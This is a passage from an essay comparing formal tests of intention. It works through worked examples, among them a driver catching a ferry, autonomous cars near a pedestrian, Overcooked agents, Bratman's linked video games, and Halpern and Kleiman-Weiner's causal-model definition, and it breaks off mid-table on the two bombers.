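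They also tested two other drivers on the same trace. According to the thesis, the first driver was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose, the second ignored the pedestrian, and the third was cautious.

| Driver | Traces examined | Quotient | Average scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
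| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace, but a single counterfactual trace with a high scope separated them clearly. The analysis of the reckless driver reached the limit of 100 traces, with the quotient settling near 0.53. More traces would probably not have helped, because this driver was trying neither to hit the pedestrian nor to avoid a collision. Cano Córdoba proposes that such middling quotients can indicate negligence or recklessness. If so, "not enough evidence" is a misleading label for this case, since the evidence points fairly clearly to a third kind of behaviour.

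The results match the way the drivers were built, but this is a modest test. According to the thesis, both the trace and the original driver were made by hand to illustrate the method, and a proper validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of intention. Both versions also define a collision as the car and the pedestrian being within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. This would include a pedestrian at the far end of the street, so "and" was presumably meant.

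### What the thesis changes

The figures in the case study are the same in both versions, apart from the extra information about the drivers, but the thesis swaps the labels for two kinds of variable. In the 2023 version, the investigator varies the "integral" variables. In the 2025 thesis, the integral variables describe the events themselves, such as the positions and speed of the car, and stay fixed, while the investigator varies "peripheral" variables such as the slipperiness of the road.

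The thesis also applies the quotient to any set of states, not just to a trace. For example, an investigator could apply it to all the states where a car is near a wall to see whether the car tends to drive into walls.

A larger addition is a definition of commitment, which Cano Córdoba relates to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to an outcome along a trace if, from some point on, its quotient is above a high threshold whenever the outcome is still feasible (*P*ₘₐₓ is above some small number) and not yet nearly certain (*P*ₘᵢₙ is below 1 minus that number). A committed agent may therefore give up once success becomes too unlikely, or turn to something else once success is nearly certain.

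Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. Once the car has hit the pedestrian, the outcome is certain and the condition requires nothing more. We can therefore choose the last state of the trace as the point from which the agent was committed, and every driver in the case study meets the definition. The definition should also require that commitment begin early enough.

Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the model in the thesis does not include beliefs. Suppose a car's camera mistakes 30 for 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car accelerates to 80 in slow zones. The quotient may show evidence that the car intends to break the limit, although it is only trying to drive as fast as the law allows. Cano Córdoba replies that, for other road users, the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding because it is systematic. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but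 it does not make the speeding intentional in Bratman's sense. A test based on the car's own expectations would not show evidence of intent to speed.

Ignorance causes the same trouble in Ann's case. In the fog, she does best to take the motorway, which gives her a 0.6 chance of catching the ferry. But if the investigator's model includes the true direction of the harbour, the best policy is to take the coast road and turn the right way, which gives a 0.9 chance. Ann's quotient is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, below the upper threshold even though she did everything she could. Comparing her only with policies that make the same turn whichever way the harbour lies would raise her quotient to 1. But under those policies the motorway gives 0.6 and the coast road 0.45, so the scope would drop to 0.15. The verdict would still be "not enough evidence", this time because the fog left her with little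 influence.

### Attributing intentions in order to explain a policy

An investigator needs a model of the environment and of the agent's policy to compute a quotient, but can often only watch the agent. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) build a model from observations alone and use it to explain what an agent is doing.

A *policy graph* has a node for each kind of situation, described by simple statements such as "the agent is holding an onion". Its edges record how often the agent took each action there, and how often each new situation followed. A person watching the agent suggests some "desires". Each consists of a set of situations and an action to perform in them, for example delivering soup when holding soup at the counter. The agent's *intention value* for a desire in a given situation is the probability, according to the graph,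 that the agent will fulfil that desire. A program computes this probability by working backwards from the situations where the agent can fulfil the desire.

The intention value corresponds to *P*ₐ, without any comparison to the best or worst possible policy. Ann's value for boarding the ferry is 0.9 when she leaves home, because she never wavers but may be unlucky. Another driver, who lives where the harbour branch always works but takes it only nine times out of ten, also has a value of 0.9. If no helicopter is available, Ann's quotient is 1 and his is 0.9, so only the quotient distinguishes the two cases.

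To decide when to attribute an intention, the person sets a *commitment threshold*, and ignores all intention values below it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures to show what this choice costs:

- The *attributed intention probability* is the share of the time when at least the threshold value is reached, so that the observer can attribute the intention.
- The *expected intention* is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention, given that the observer has attributed it.

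For example, suppose an agent spends half its time in situations with a value of 0.9 and half in situations with a value of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, we can explain its behaviour half the time, and the agent fulfils the intention we attribute to it in 90 per cent of those cases. If we lower the threshold to 0.3, we can always explain its behaviour, but the agent fulfils the intention in only 65 per cent of cases.

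They tested the method on Overcooked, a game where two agents make onion soup together by putting three onions in a pot, waiting, pouring the soup into a dish and delivering it. The desires were to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a partly filled pot and to deliver soup. One pair had learned together by trial and error. In another, one agent imitated human players and the other had learned to work with it. A random agent with a trained partner served as a baseline. Each graph came from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.

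In a cramped kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the graphs showed that in both trained pairs one agent mostly cooked and the other mostly served. The agents that had learned together never did each other's job, while the human-like agent occasionally served. The random agent very rarely fulfilled a desire.

In another kitchen, a counter separated the agents, and one of them could only pass ingredients across. This agent had no attributed intentions, because it could not reach a pot or the serving area. It could have been intending to pass onions to its partner, but the list of desires did not include that. The partner in the human-like pair spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions, and it had no attributed intention during these periods either. A person in the same position would normally say she was waiting *in order to* cook.

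In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, an earlier version of this work, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) suggest using such gaps to come up with new desires to test. The observer looks at the situations where the agent has no apparent intention, guesses what it might be doing there and runs the analysis again.

The observer can also use the graph to explain what an agent does at a single moment. In one common situation in the cramped kitchen, an agent held a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The agent's value for serving was 0.505, barely enough to count as an intention. According to the graph, it used the pot because doing so raised this value by 0.08 on average. It often went no further when its partner was near the dishes and might be about to serve instead. With a threshold of 0.51, the observer would have had to conclude that the agent had no intention to serve.

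One of the two ways of answering "why" fails for a consistent agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues count a desire as the reason for an action if the action is expected to raise the intention value. But that value already reflects what the agent usually does. Ann always takes the coast road, so her value is 0.9 both at home and at the fork, and by this criterion she had no reason to take it. Under their other criterion, it is enough that the action *might* raise the value. Ann then has a reason to take the harbour branch, because her value rises to 1 if she gets through. Neither criterion compares what she did with actions she never takes, because the graph contains no information about those.

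### Inverse planning

Psychologists and computer scientists have also approached the problem with probability theory. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. *Inverse planning* starts from what someone did and works out which goal would make it likely. It treats a near-optimal action as evidence for a goal and combines this evidence with how plausible the goal was to begin with. For possible goals *g*, Bayes' rule gives

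*P*(*g* | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *P*(*g*) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before we saw any actions, and *P*(actions | *g*) is the *likelihood*. A common assumption is that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)) ÷ Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*′, *g*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) is how well action *a* serves goal *g* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes one of the best actions. The earlier calculation of how much a tie reveals in Hanabi was a simple case of this, with a prior of one half and a player who never made mistakes.

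Suppose we see Ann take the coast road and then the harbour branch, and we think she wants either to catch the ferry or to see the lighthouse. Let *Q* be the best chance of success that each action leaves her, and let β be 5. If she wants the ferry, *Q* at home is 0.9 for the coast road and 0.6 for the alternative, so she takes the coast road with probability 0.82. At the fork, *Q* is 0.9 for the harbour branch and 0 for the other, so she takes the harbour branch with probability 0.99. If she wants to see the lighthouse, she takes the coast road with probability 0.99, but she has already seen it by the time she reaches the fork, so she takes each branch with probability 0.5.

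| Goal | Prior | Coast road | Harbour branch | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the ferry | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| See the lighthouse | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The last column gives the probability of each goal after we see both actions. With equal priors, the ferry's probability would be 0.62. After the coast road alone, it would be only 0.45, because someone who wants to see the lighthouse has even more reason to take that road. Ann's quotient is 1 for both outcomes, so it cannot distinguish between them.

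Several experiments have compared this kind of inference with human judgement. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of several marked points. People rated how likely each point was to be the goal, sometimes while the figure was still moving and sometimes in retrospect, for an earlier moment. A model in which the figure planned fairly well but could change its goal matched these ratings best. In another experiment, people saw several journeys and predicted the next one, and a model that allowed for intermediate goals matched their predictions better.

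*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*, by Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), extended the method to beliefs. In its best-known scene, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look round a corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to infer that he was hoping for a third truck, a Mexican one, even though it was not there that day and no action of his could have got him Mexican food. A model that inferred desires and beliefs together reached the same conclusion, though it matched people's judgements of his desires better than those of his beliefs.

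These experiments show that the models predict which goals people attribute to animated figures, but they cannot show that the attributions are correct, because the figures have no goals.

In *goal recognition*, programs use similar reasoning to work out what another agent is trying to do. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, run an ordinary planning program twice for each possible goal. The first run finds the best plan that fits what the observer has seen, and the second finds the best plan that does not. If the second plan is much worse than the first, the observed actions are strong evidence for that goal. The observer then combines this evidence with how likely each goal was beforehand, and doesn't need to have seen every step.

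### What a prior adds

A quotient of 0.84 for hitting a pedestrian does not mean there is an 84 per cent chance that the car was aiming for him. To estimate that chance, we would also need to know how often cars aim for pedestrians, and how often a car with no such aim behaves like this one. Suppose the observed behaviour is 20 times as likely from a car that is trying to hit someone as from one that isn't, and that one car in a thousand is trying to hit someone. The probability that this car was trying to is then (20 × 0.001) ÷ (20 × 0.001 + 0.999), or about 2 per cent. If we had started with even odds, the probability would be about 95 per cent, though the quotient would be the same.

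The prior lets an observer dismiss strange goals that happen to fit the behaviour, but the observer needs some basis for choosing it. For human drivers, we know roughly how rare deliberate collisions are. For a new kind of autonomous car there may be no such record, and an investigator and a manufacturer could defend very different priors. The quotient avoids this dispute, though the investigator still has to choose thresholds and comparison policies.

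Inverse planning also requires a list of possible goals, and the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1. If Ann was driving to a café at the harbour, and the café was not on the list, the calculation above would still give the ferry a probability of 0.94.

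## When does the most promising action fail to reveal an intention?

We know that Ann wanted to catch the ferry and did not care about the lighthouse, so we can use her drive to check the best-action test. The calculations below apply the published definitions to invented cases. They do not come from Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues or Cano Córdoba and colleagues, who might have replies to them.

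### One road, two outcomes

Without the helicopter, the coast road is the single best action both for catching the ferry (0.9 against 0.6) and for passing the lighthouse (1 against 0), so by the test Ann intends both. Taking the size of the lead into account makes the result worse, because the coast road's lead is larger for the lighthouse (1) than for the ferry (0.3).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a harder case. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut, but he may also want a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus could sell him. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he went for the haircut. An observer could rule out the lighthouse by learning that Ann is indifferent to lighthouses, but learning that Larry wants both things would not show which one he went for. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the desire that explains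 the trip is the one that caused it, and some formal definitions of intention also use this idea.

### Half of all propositions

The lighthouse is one of many outcomes that pass the test by accident, and in the simplest cases we can count them. Suppose an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*, and the result comes one step later. The chance an action gives to ¬*p* (not-*p*) is one minus the chance it gives to *p*, that is, *v*(*a*, ¬*p*) = 1 − *v*(*a*, *p*). So if *a* gives *p* the higher chance, *b* gives ¬*p* the higher chance. If we leave out propositions that are certain or impossible, for which the actions always tie, and assume there are no other ties, the agent counts as intending exactly one of *p* and ¬*p* whichever action she takes, and therefore half of the remaining propositions.

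For example, suppose Ann has already settled on the harbour branch and only has to choose between the two roads. There are three possible outcomes: she catches the ferry, she reaches the harbour too late, or she turns back because the road is closed. Rockfalls close the coast road slightly more often than accidents close the motorway.

| Proposition | Coast road | Motorway | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
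| She catches the ferry | 0.90 | 0.60 | Coast road |
| She arrives too late | 0.02 | 0.35 | Motorway |
| She turns back | 0.08 | 0.05 | Coast road |
| She does not catch the ferry | 0.10 | 0.40 | Motorway |
| She does not arrive too late | 0.98 | 0.65 | Coast road |
| She does not turn back | 0.92 | 0.95 | Motorway |

If Ann takes the coast road, she counts as intending to catch the ferry, to turn back and not to arrive too late. Nobody would say she intends to turn back. She also knows she cannot both turn back and catch the ferry, so under the test she has two incompatible intentions. Bratman would call holding both irrational, although Ann has done nothing unreasonable.

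With *n* possible outcomes, she counts as intending 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 propositions, which is 3 for three outcomes and 511 for ten.

With more than two actions, each is best for a smaller share of the propositions on average, but the shares can be very uneven. Suppose a third road gives the three outcomes chances of 0.75, 0.185 and 0.065, each halfway between the chances on the other two roads. Its chance of making any proposition true is then also halfway between theirs, so it is never the best. A driver who took this road for its views, but also hoped to catch the ferry, would count as intending nothing.

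### Best for catching and best for missing

Over several steps, a single action can be the best one for both a proposition and its negation. When Ann leaves home, the calculation gives these values:

| First action | Value for catching the ferry | Value for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 0.9 (by the harbour branch) | 1 (by the village branch) |
| Motorway | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The coast road is the only best action in both columns, so when Ann leaves home she counts as intending to catch the ferry and also as intending to miss it. The calculation assumes the best later choice for each proposition, so one column assumes she will turn towards the harbour and the other assumes she will turn towards the village, although she cannot do both.

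The coast road's two values add up to 1.9, whereas the motorway's add up to 1. The extra 0.9 is the scope of agency Ann will still have at the fork, where she can make her chance of catching the ferry anything from 0 to 0.9. An action is best for both *p* and ¬*p* whenever it lets her make *p* more likely, and also less likely, than any other action would. The test therefore favours actions that keep her options open. Someone who had not yet decided whether to catch the ferry might take the coast road for that reason.

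Ann's turn into the harbour branch removes the contradiction, because catching the ferry is the only outcome that passes the test at both steps. But if her car breaks down before the fork, the observer still has two contradictory verdicts.

Judging the whole policy removes the contradiction from the start. A policy fixes what Ann will do at the fork, so its chances of catching and missing the ferry add up to 1. Taking the coast road to the harbour gives 0.9 and 0.1, taking it to the village gives 0 and 1, and the motorway gives 0.6 and 0.4. A policy with the highest chance of ¬*p* therefore has the lowest chance of *p*, so one policy can have the highest chance of both only if all policies are tied.

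Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid this problem because they judge policies, but someone who only sees Ann leave home has to guess what she will do at the fork. Even knowing her policy would not rule out an intention to pass the lighthouse, since driving along the coast to the harbour also gives her the highest possible chance of passing it.

### Turning down the helicopter

The test can also miss a real intention. When a helicopter would give Ann a 0.95 chance of catching the ferry, she rationally turns it down because of the cost, so by the strict test she does not intend to catch the ferry.

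Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept the strict rule for agents with perfect knowledge of their environment, and relax it because real agents lack such knowledge. But Ann's probabilities are correct, and she still doesn't choose the action most likely to get her to the ferry on time. The helicopter would raise her chance by 0.05 at a cost of 8, so it would be worth taking only if she valued catching the ferry at more than 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160, and she values it at 10. The strict rule fits someone who wants one thing and hardly minds what it costs, but most people care about several things.

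The intention-quotient is less strict. When Ann leaves home, her quotient is about 0.95 for catching the ferry and 1 for passing the lighthouse. Over the whole drive, her quotient for the ferry rises to (0.9 + 0.9) ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 0.97, because she makes the best available choice at the fork, while her quotient for the lighthouse stays at 1. Both are well above the 0.75 threshold, but the quotient for the lighthouse is higher, even though she does not care about passing it.

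In other cases the quotient is wrong about the ferry itself. Suppose both roads are closed to cars, so Ann can only take a bus, fly or stay at home. The bus costs nothing and gives her a 0.2 chance of catching the ferry, so its expected utility is 2. Flying is worth 1.5 and staying at home is worth 0. She takes the bus, and her only reason is to catch the ferry. Her quotient is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the scope is 0.95. Under the thresholds from the car study, this is "evidence of non-intentional behavior" towards catching the ferry, the same classification as for the cautious driver who was trying not to hit the pedestrian.

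The investigator may leave some policies out of the comparison. Leaving out the helicopter would raise Ann's quotient to 1, but the investigator would have to know that it was too expensive for her, which takes some knowledge of what she values.

### Aiming at two targets

People also hold back from maximising the chance of one outcome when they are pursuing another that competes with it, as the player does in Bratman's case of two linked video games. Bratman builds up to this case from two simpler ones. In the first, the player has only one game, and he may well have intended to hit the target that he hit. In the second, he plays two separate games and hits only target 1, but he must have had the same intention towards both targets, because he tried equally hard at each. In the third, the machines are linked so that they shut down if he is about to hit both targets. The two intentions are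 then incompatible, although it is still sensible to play both games.

*Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* (Speaks 2004) breaks Bratman's argument against the Simple View into three premises. The Simple View is that we intend whatever we do intentionally. The first premise is that the player hit target 1 intentionally. The second is that he intended to hit target 1 if and only if he intended to hit target 2. The third is that anyone who is not open to rational criticism has intentions that fit together into one plan consistent with his beliefs.

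To apply the best-action test, suppose the two shots are independent and each has a 0.3 chance of being on target, whether he plays one game or both. If he plays both linked games, he hits target 1 only when his shot at target 1 is on target and his shot at target 2 is not, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Games played | Hits target 1 | Hits target 2 | Hits one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
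| Both | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Game 1 only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Game 2 only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Playing only game 1 gives the best chance of hitting target 1, so a player who plays both games does not count as intending to hit target 1. The same is true of target 2, but he does count as intending to hit one of the two. This is close to Bratman's view. He thinks the player might intend to try for each target, to hit each if he can, or just to hit one of them. If the games are not linked, playing both gives a 0.3 chance of hitting each target. This ties for the best chance, so the player counts as intending to hit each, which Bratman also accepts as plausible.

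The agreement depends on the player's other options. Suppose one coin starts both machines, and he can only play both games or walk away. Playing both now gives him the best chance of hitting target 1 (0.21, against 0 if he walks away) and the best chance of hitting target 2. He therefore counts as intending to hit each target, even though he knows he cannot hit both and his attitude to them may not have changed.

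The test is worse at identifying what he did intentionally. Suppose he hits target 1 while playing both games, when he could have played one alone. Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues call an outcome an accident if the player did not take a best action for it, so by their definition this hit is an accident, even though he was aiming at the target and hit it through skill.

### Must we intend what we do intentionally?

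A defender of the Simple View could say that all the player did intentionally was hit *one* of the targets, which he could intend without inconsistency. Bratman agrees that this would be right in some similar cases, such as when someone with a single gun can aim only at a pair of targets close together. But here the player watches target 1, adjusts his aim to it, and stops trying when he sees that he has hit it. Bratman thinks this makes hitting target 1 in particular intentional.

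Another objection is that the demand for consistency may apply only to intentions for the future. Bratman replies that the player may have planned his games that morning as part of his day, and that his intentions remain part of that plan when he starts to play. He adds that we don't hold beliefs about the present to a weaker standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

A more serious objection is that consistency is only a presumption, which a good enough reason can override. If intending to hit each target is the best way to win the reward, perhaps the player should have both intentions. Bratman replies that the player only needs to *try* to hit each. Speaks doubts that this answers the objection, because people who think that acting intentionally requires a matching intention will probably think that trying requires one too.

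Speaks also compares the case to the paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes the book contains a mistake, because she knows she is fallible. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she may be reasonable in holding them. If so, perhaps inconsistent intentions can be reasonable too. The comparison is suggestive, but the author's inconsistency is spread over hundreds of statements and she does not know which to give up, whereas the player knows exactly which two outcomes exclude each other.

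According to the encyclopedia's entry on intention, some philosophers instead say the player has a *partial* intention to hit each target, by analogy with partial belief. Philosophers who think intentions face no special demands of consistency would reject Speaks's third premise. On the other side, Di Nucci (2009), in *Simply, false*, argues that five published objections to Bratman's example, including one by Hugh McCann, all fail.

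Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of what happens to the example if we replace plain belief with degrees of belief. Suppose the link between the machines fails one time in a thousand, so the player has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00009 chance of hitting both targets. He is no longer certain that he won't hit both, so a consistency requirement based on certainty would allow him to intend to hit each. Yet his strategy and state of mind may have hardly changed. Bratman could say that the player still believes, in the ordinary sense, that he won't hit both. A formal version of the argument would then have to specify how improbable an outcome must be before an agent counts as believing that it won't happen.

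Bratman still connects intentional action to intention, but more loosely. Someone who does something intentionally is typically carrying out some intention, though it may be an intention to do something else. He says that hitting target 1 is within the *motivational potential* of the player's intention, meaning that the player could hit it intentionally while carrying that intention out. Bratman acknowledges that the term labels the connection without explaining it. The rough conditions he suggests for this case are that the player wants to hit the target, intends to try for that reason, and then hits it in the way he was trying to, through his own skill.

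The player does the same thing whether he intends to hit a target or only intends to try, but Bratman argues that the two intentions constrain the player's other plans differently. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to give up any plan to hit target 2. Playing both games is therefore some evidence that he intends to hit neither target. The best-action test detects this lack of intention only when playing one game alone is an option.

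Speaks finds another of Bratman's examples more convincing. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. If they are a family heirloom and he notices that he is wearing them down, we would probably say that he does so intentionally. But he does not look for ways to wear them down, as he might look for a way to get to the track on time. Similarly, if the council moved the road inland, Ann would not look for another way to see the lighthouse. We cannot tell this from her choice of road, because it does not show what else she would have planned.

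### What the defences repair

One defence is to treat the test only as evidence. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat their own method this way, partly because a policy does not reveal what the agent believed. The coast road can then support two opposite aims without contradiction. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be trying to catch the ferry, trying to miss it, or choosing at random, and that she never makes mistakes in pursuing an aim. After she takes the coast road, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so both aims have become more likely and random choice less likely. When she turns towards the harbour, the probabilities become 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

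But this kind of evidence can mislead if the observer makes wrong assumptions about what someone with a given aim would do. An observer who assumes that anyone who wants to catch the ferry will take the surest route, regardless of cost, will conclude that a person who turns down the helicopter doesn't want to catch it. To avoid this, the observer has to take the helicopter's cost into account when predicting what someone with that aim would do.

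Another defence is to restrict the propositions we test. An investigator might ask only about a collision, and an analyst of a game only about winning and losing. This excludes most of the propositions in the halving result, but not the one about seeing the lighthouse, because that is an ordinary reason to take a coast road. We could leave it out only if we already knew that Ann did not care about seeing the lighthouse.

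Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues hope that more general propositions will describe intentions better. In the example with three outcomes, we could require a proposition to cover at least two of them. Ann would then no longer count as intending to turn back, but she would no longer count as intending to catch the ferry either. She would count only as intending not to arrive too late.

Comparing many situations better distinguishes the ferry from the lighthouse. Suppose that on another day roadworks reduce the harbour branch's chance to 0.3. Ann takes the motorway, which has an expected utility of 6 against 3 for the coast road. Her quotient for the lighthouse that day is 0. If we average her quotients on leaving home for the two days, weighted by scope as before, the ferry gets (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95), or about 0.79, and the lighthouse gets 0.5. The ferry now has the higher quotient and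 is the only one above the threshold.

The helicopter is still a problem. With a second day of roadworks, the lighthouse's score drops to 0.33, but the ferry's drops to 0.74, just below the threshold. The comparison therefore ranks the two outcomes correctly, but whether the ferry counts as intentional for Ann depends on how many days of each kind the investigator includes.

If we infer an intention from many situations together, we may also find what an agent tends to aim at rather than what she was aiming at on one occasion. For example, Larry may go to Gus for a haircut almost every time and still have gone this morning for the soda.

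Adding more situations also cannot separate outcomes that always occur together. Suppose the lighthouse stood at the harbour mouth, so that everyone who caught the ferry passed it and nobody else could. Every policy would then give the two outcomes the same chance on every day in the model. Ann's quotients would be identical whether she wanted the crossing or the view.

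## Can intention be defined by the outcome that made the agent act?

Even if the lighthouse stood at the harbour mouth, we could ask which road Ann would take if she would catch the ferry just as often on the motorway. If she would then be equally happy to take the motorway, she was taking the coast road to catch the ferry, but if she would still insist on the coast road, she must have had some other reason. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases a definition of intention on this question.

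### Fixing an outcome

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables, such as whether there is a jam on the motorway, get their values from outside the model, and a complete list of these values is a *setting*. The equations determine all the other variables from the setting and the agent's action. To make an *intervention* on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value. This can change whatever depends on the variable, but not what the variable depends on. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather.

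The agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to the possible settings and equations. Suppose she performs action *a*. She *intends to affect* a variable if it belongs to some set of variables *O* that meets two conditions:

- If we fix the variables in *O* at the values *a* would give them in each setting, some alternative action has at least as high an expected utility as *a*.
- No smaller set contained in *O* has this effect.

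The alternatives come from a *reference set*, which the modeller chooses. In symbols, the first condition is

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as under *a*)

where EU is expected utility and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ in the reference set.

We can apply this to Ann using ten equally likely settings. The motorway and the harbour branch are both clear in six of them, only the harbour branch is clear in three, and neither is clear in the remaining one. Her action, taking the coast road and then the harbour branch, has an expected utility of 9. The alternative is the motorway.

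| What we fix | Expected utility of the motorway |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Whether she catches the ferry | 9 |
| Whether she passes the lighthouse | 6 |
| Both | 9 |

With the ferry outcome fixed, Ann catches the ferry in nine settings when she takes the motorway, because she would have caught it in those nine by taking the coast road. The motorway is now as good as the coast road, so she intends to affect whether she catches the ferry. Fixing only whether she passes the lighthouse makes no difference. Fixing both outcomes also raises the motorway's value to 9, but this set is not minimal, because fixing the ferry outcome alone is enough. So she does not intend to affect whether she passes the lighthouse.

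The result is the same if the lighthouse stands at the harbour mouth. Whether Ann passes it then depends entirely on whether she catches the ferry, but we can still intervene on her passing the lighthouse alone, and she gains nothing if we do. The definition also separates hearing the bang from breaking the plate in the case of the man who fires at a plate to hear the bang, which Goudyme could not do. The man would have no reason to fire if he were going to hear the bang anyway, but he would still fire if the plate were going to break anyway.

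Ann also doesn't have to choose the surest way of catching the ferry. She still counts as intending to catch it if she turns down the helicopter, and even if both roads are closed and she takes the bus, which gives her a 0.2 chance of catching it. If we fix the ferry outcome as it would be if she took the bus, the value of staying at home rises from 0 to 2, the same as the value of taking the bus.

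### Several reasons at once

The definition includes the second condition and uses sets because people often have more than one reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. He gets 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. If we fixed only one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. Fixing both removes his reason to act, so the two deaths form a minimal set and he intends to affect both. If he wants only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason to act, so the minimal set does not include Sibella's.

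The definition is less successful with Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a cream soda but went to Gus the barber only for the haircut. Suppose the haircut is worth 5 to him, the soda 2, and the trip itself -1, so that going has a total utility of 6. Staying at home is worth 5 if he gets the haircut anyway, 2 if he gets the soda anyway, and 7 if he gets both. Staying is better than going only if he gets both, so the definition wrongly counts him as intending to get both. Because it derives his reasons from how much he wants each thing, it cannot represent a strong desire that played no part in his decision. Davidson's answer was that only one of the desires caused the trip, but the model cannot express this because it includes the trip's causes and effects in the world, not its causes in Larry's mind.

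### Which alternatives count?

The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent counts as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each has overheads of 1, so they are worth 8 and 6. Daniel chooses program 1, and intuitively he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if 5 schools were supported whichever program he chose, program 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would prefer it. With program 2 in the reference set, he therefore counts as intending to affect only the schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would switch to it only if both the schools and the clinics were supported anyway, so he counts as intending both.

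The same happens to Ann if the only alternative is the helicopter. With the ferry outcome fixed, the helicopter is worth 9 − 8 = 1, below the coast road's 9. With its cost fixed at zero instead, it is worth 9.5. So she counts as intending to save money, but not to catch the ferry. If the motorway is also in the reference set, she intends both. This is reasonable if we take the definition to explain why she took the coast road *rather than* some particular alternative, but then there is no single answer to what she intended in taking it.

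Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the action with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about this.

The definition also breaks down if the reference set contains an equally good action. Suppose an inland road also gives Ann a 0.9 chance. That road is already as good as the coast road before we fix anything, so the minimal set is empty and she intends nothing. But Bratman pointed out that we can settle on one of several equally attractive options. The set is also empty if Ann takes the motorway out of habit, although she knows the coast road is better. Comparing her action only with staying at home solves both problems.

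### Intending a particular result

An agent can intend to affect whether something happens without intending that it happen. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to cure cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it occurs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular value of a variable only if she thinks her action might produce it and no other value she thinks possible has a higher expected utility. Ann thus intends to catch the ferry, not to miss it.

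This condition sets no minimum probability, so it implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think "hopes" would be the more natural word. By contrast, Hal Ashton argues in a list of requirements drawn up for legal purposes that an unlikely result can still be intended, because otherwise people could commit crimes that were unlikely to succeed without being guilty of intending them.

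Bratman's video games cause more trouble for the definition. A player who plays both linked games has a 0.21 chance of hitting each target and no chance of hitting both. If each hit is worth 1, playing is worth 0.42. Now suppose he walks away, but we fix target 1 so that it has the same outcome as if he had played. Walking away is then worth 0.21. If we fix both targets, it is worth 0.42, the same as playing, so by the definition he intends to affect both. Since a hit is better than a miss for each target, he counts as intending to hit target 1 and intending to hit target 2, but Bratman said that a rational player would not have both intentions.

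### The two bombers

Moral philosophers often test accounts of intention on a pair of pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think that only the terror bomber intends the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same answer, although they do not discuss the pair. Suppose that for each pilot the enemy's surrender is worth 10, the deaths are worth −4 and the flight costs 1. Each pilot can either bomb, which is then worth 5, or stay at base.

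| What we fix | Tactical bomber stays at base | Terror bomber stays at base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
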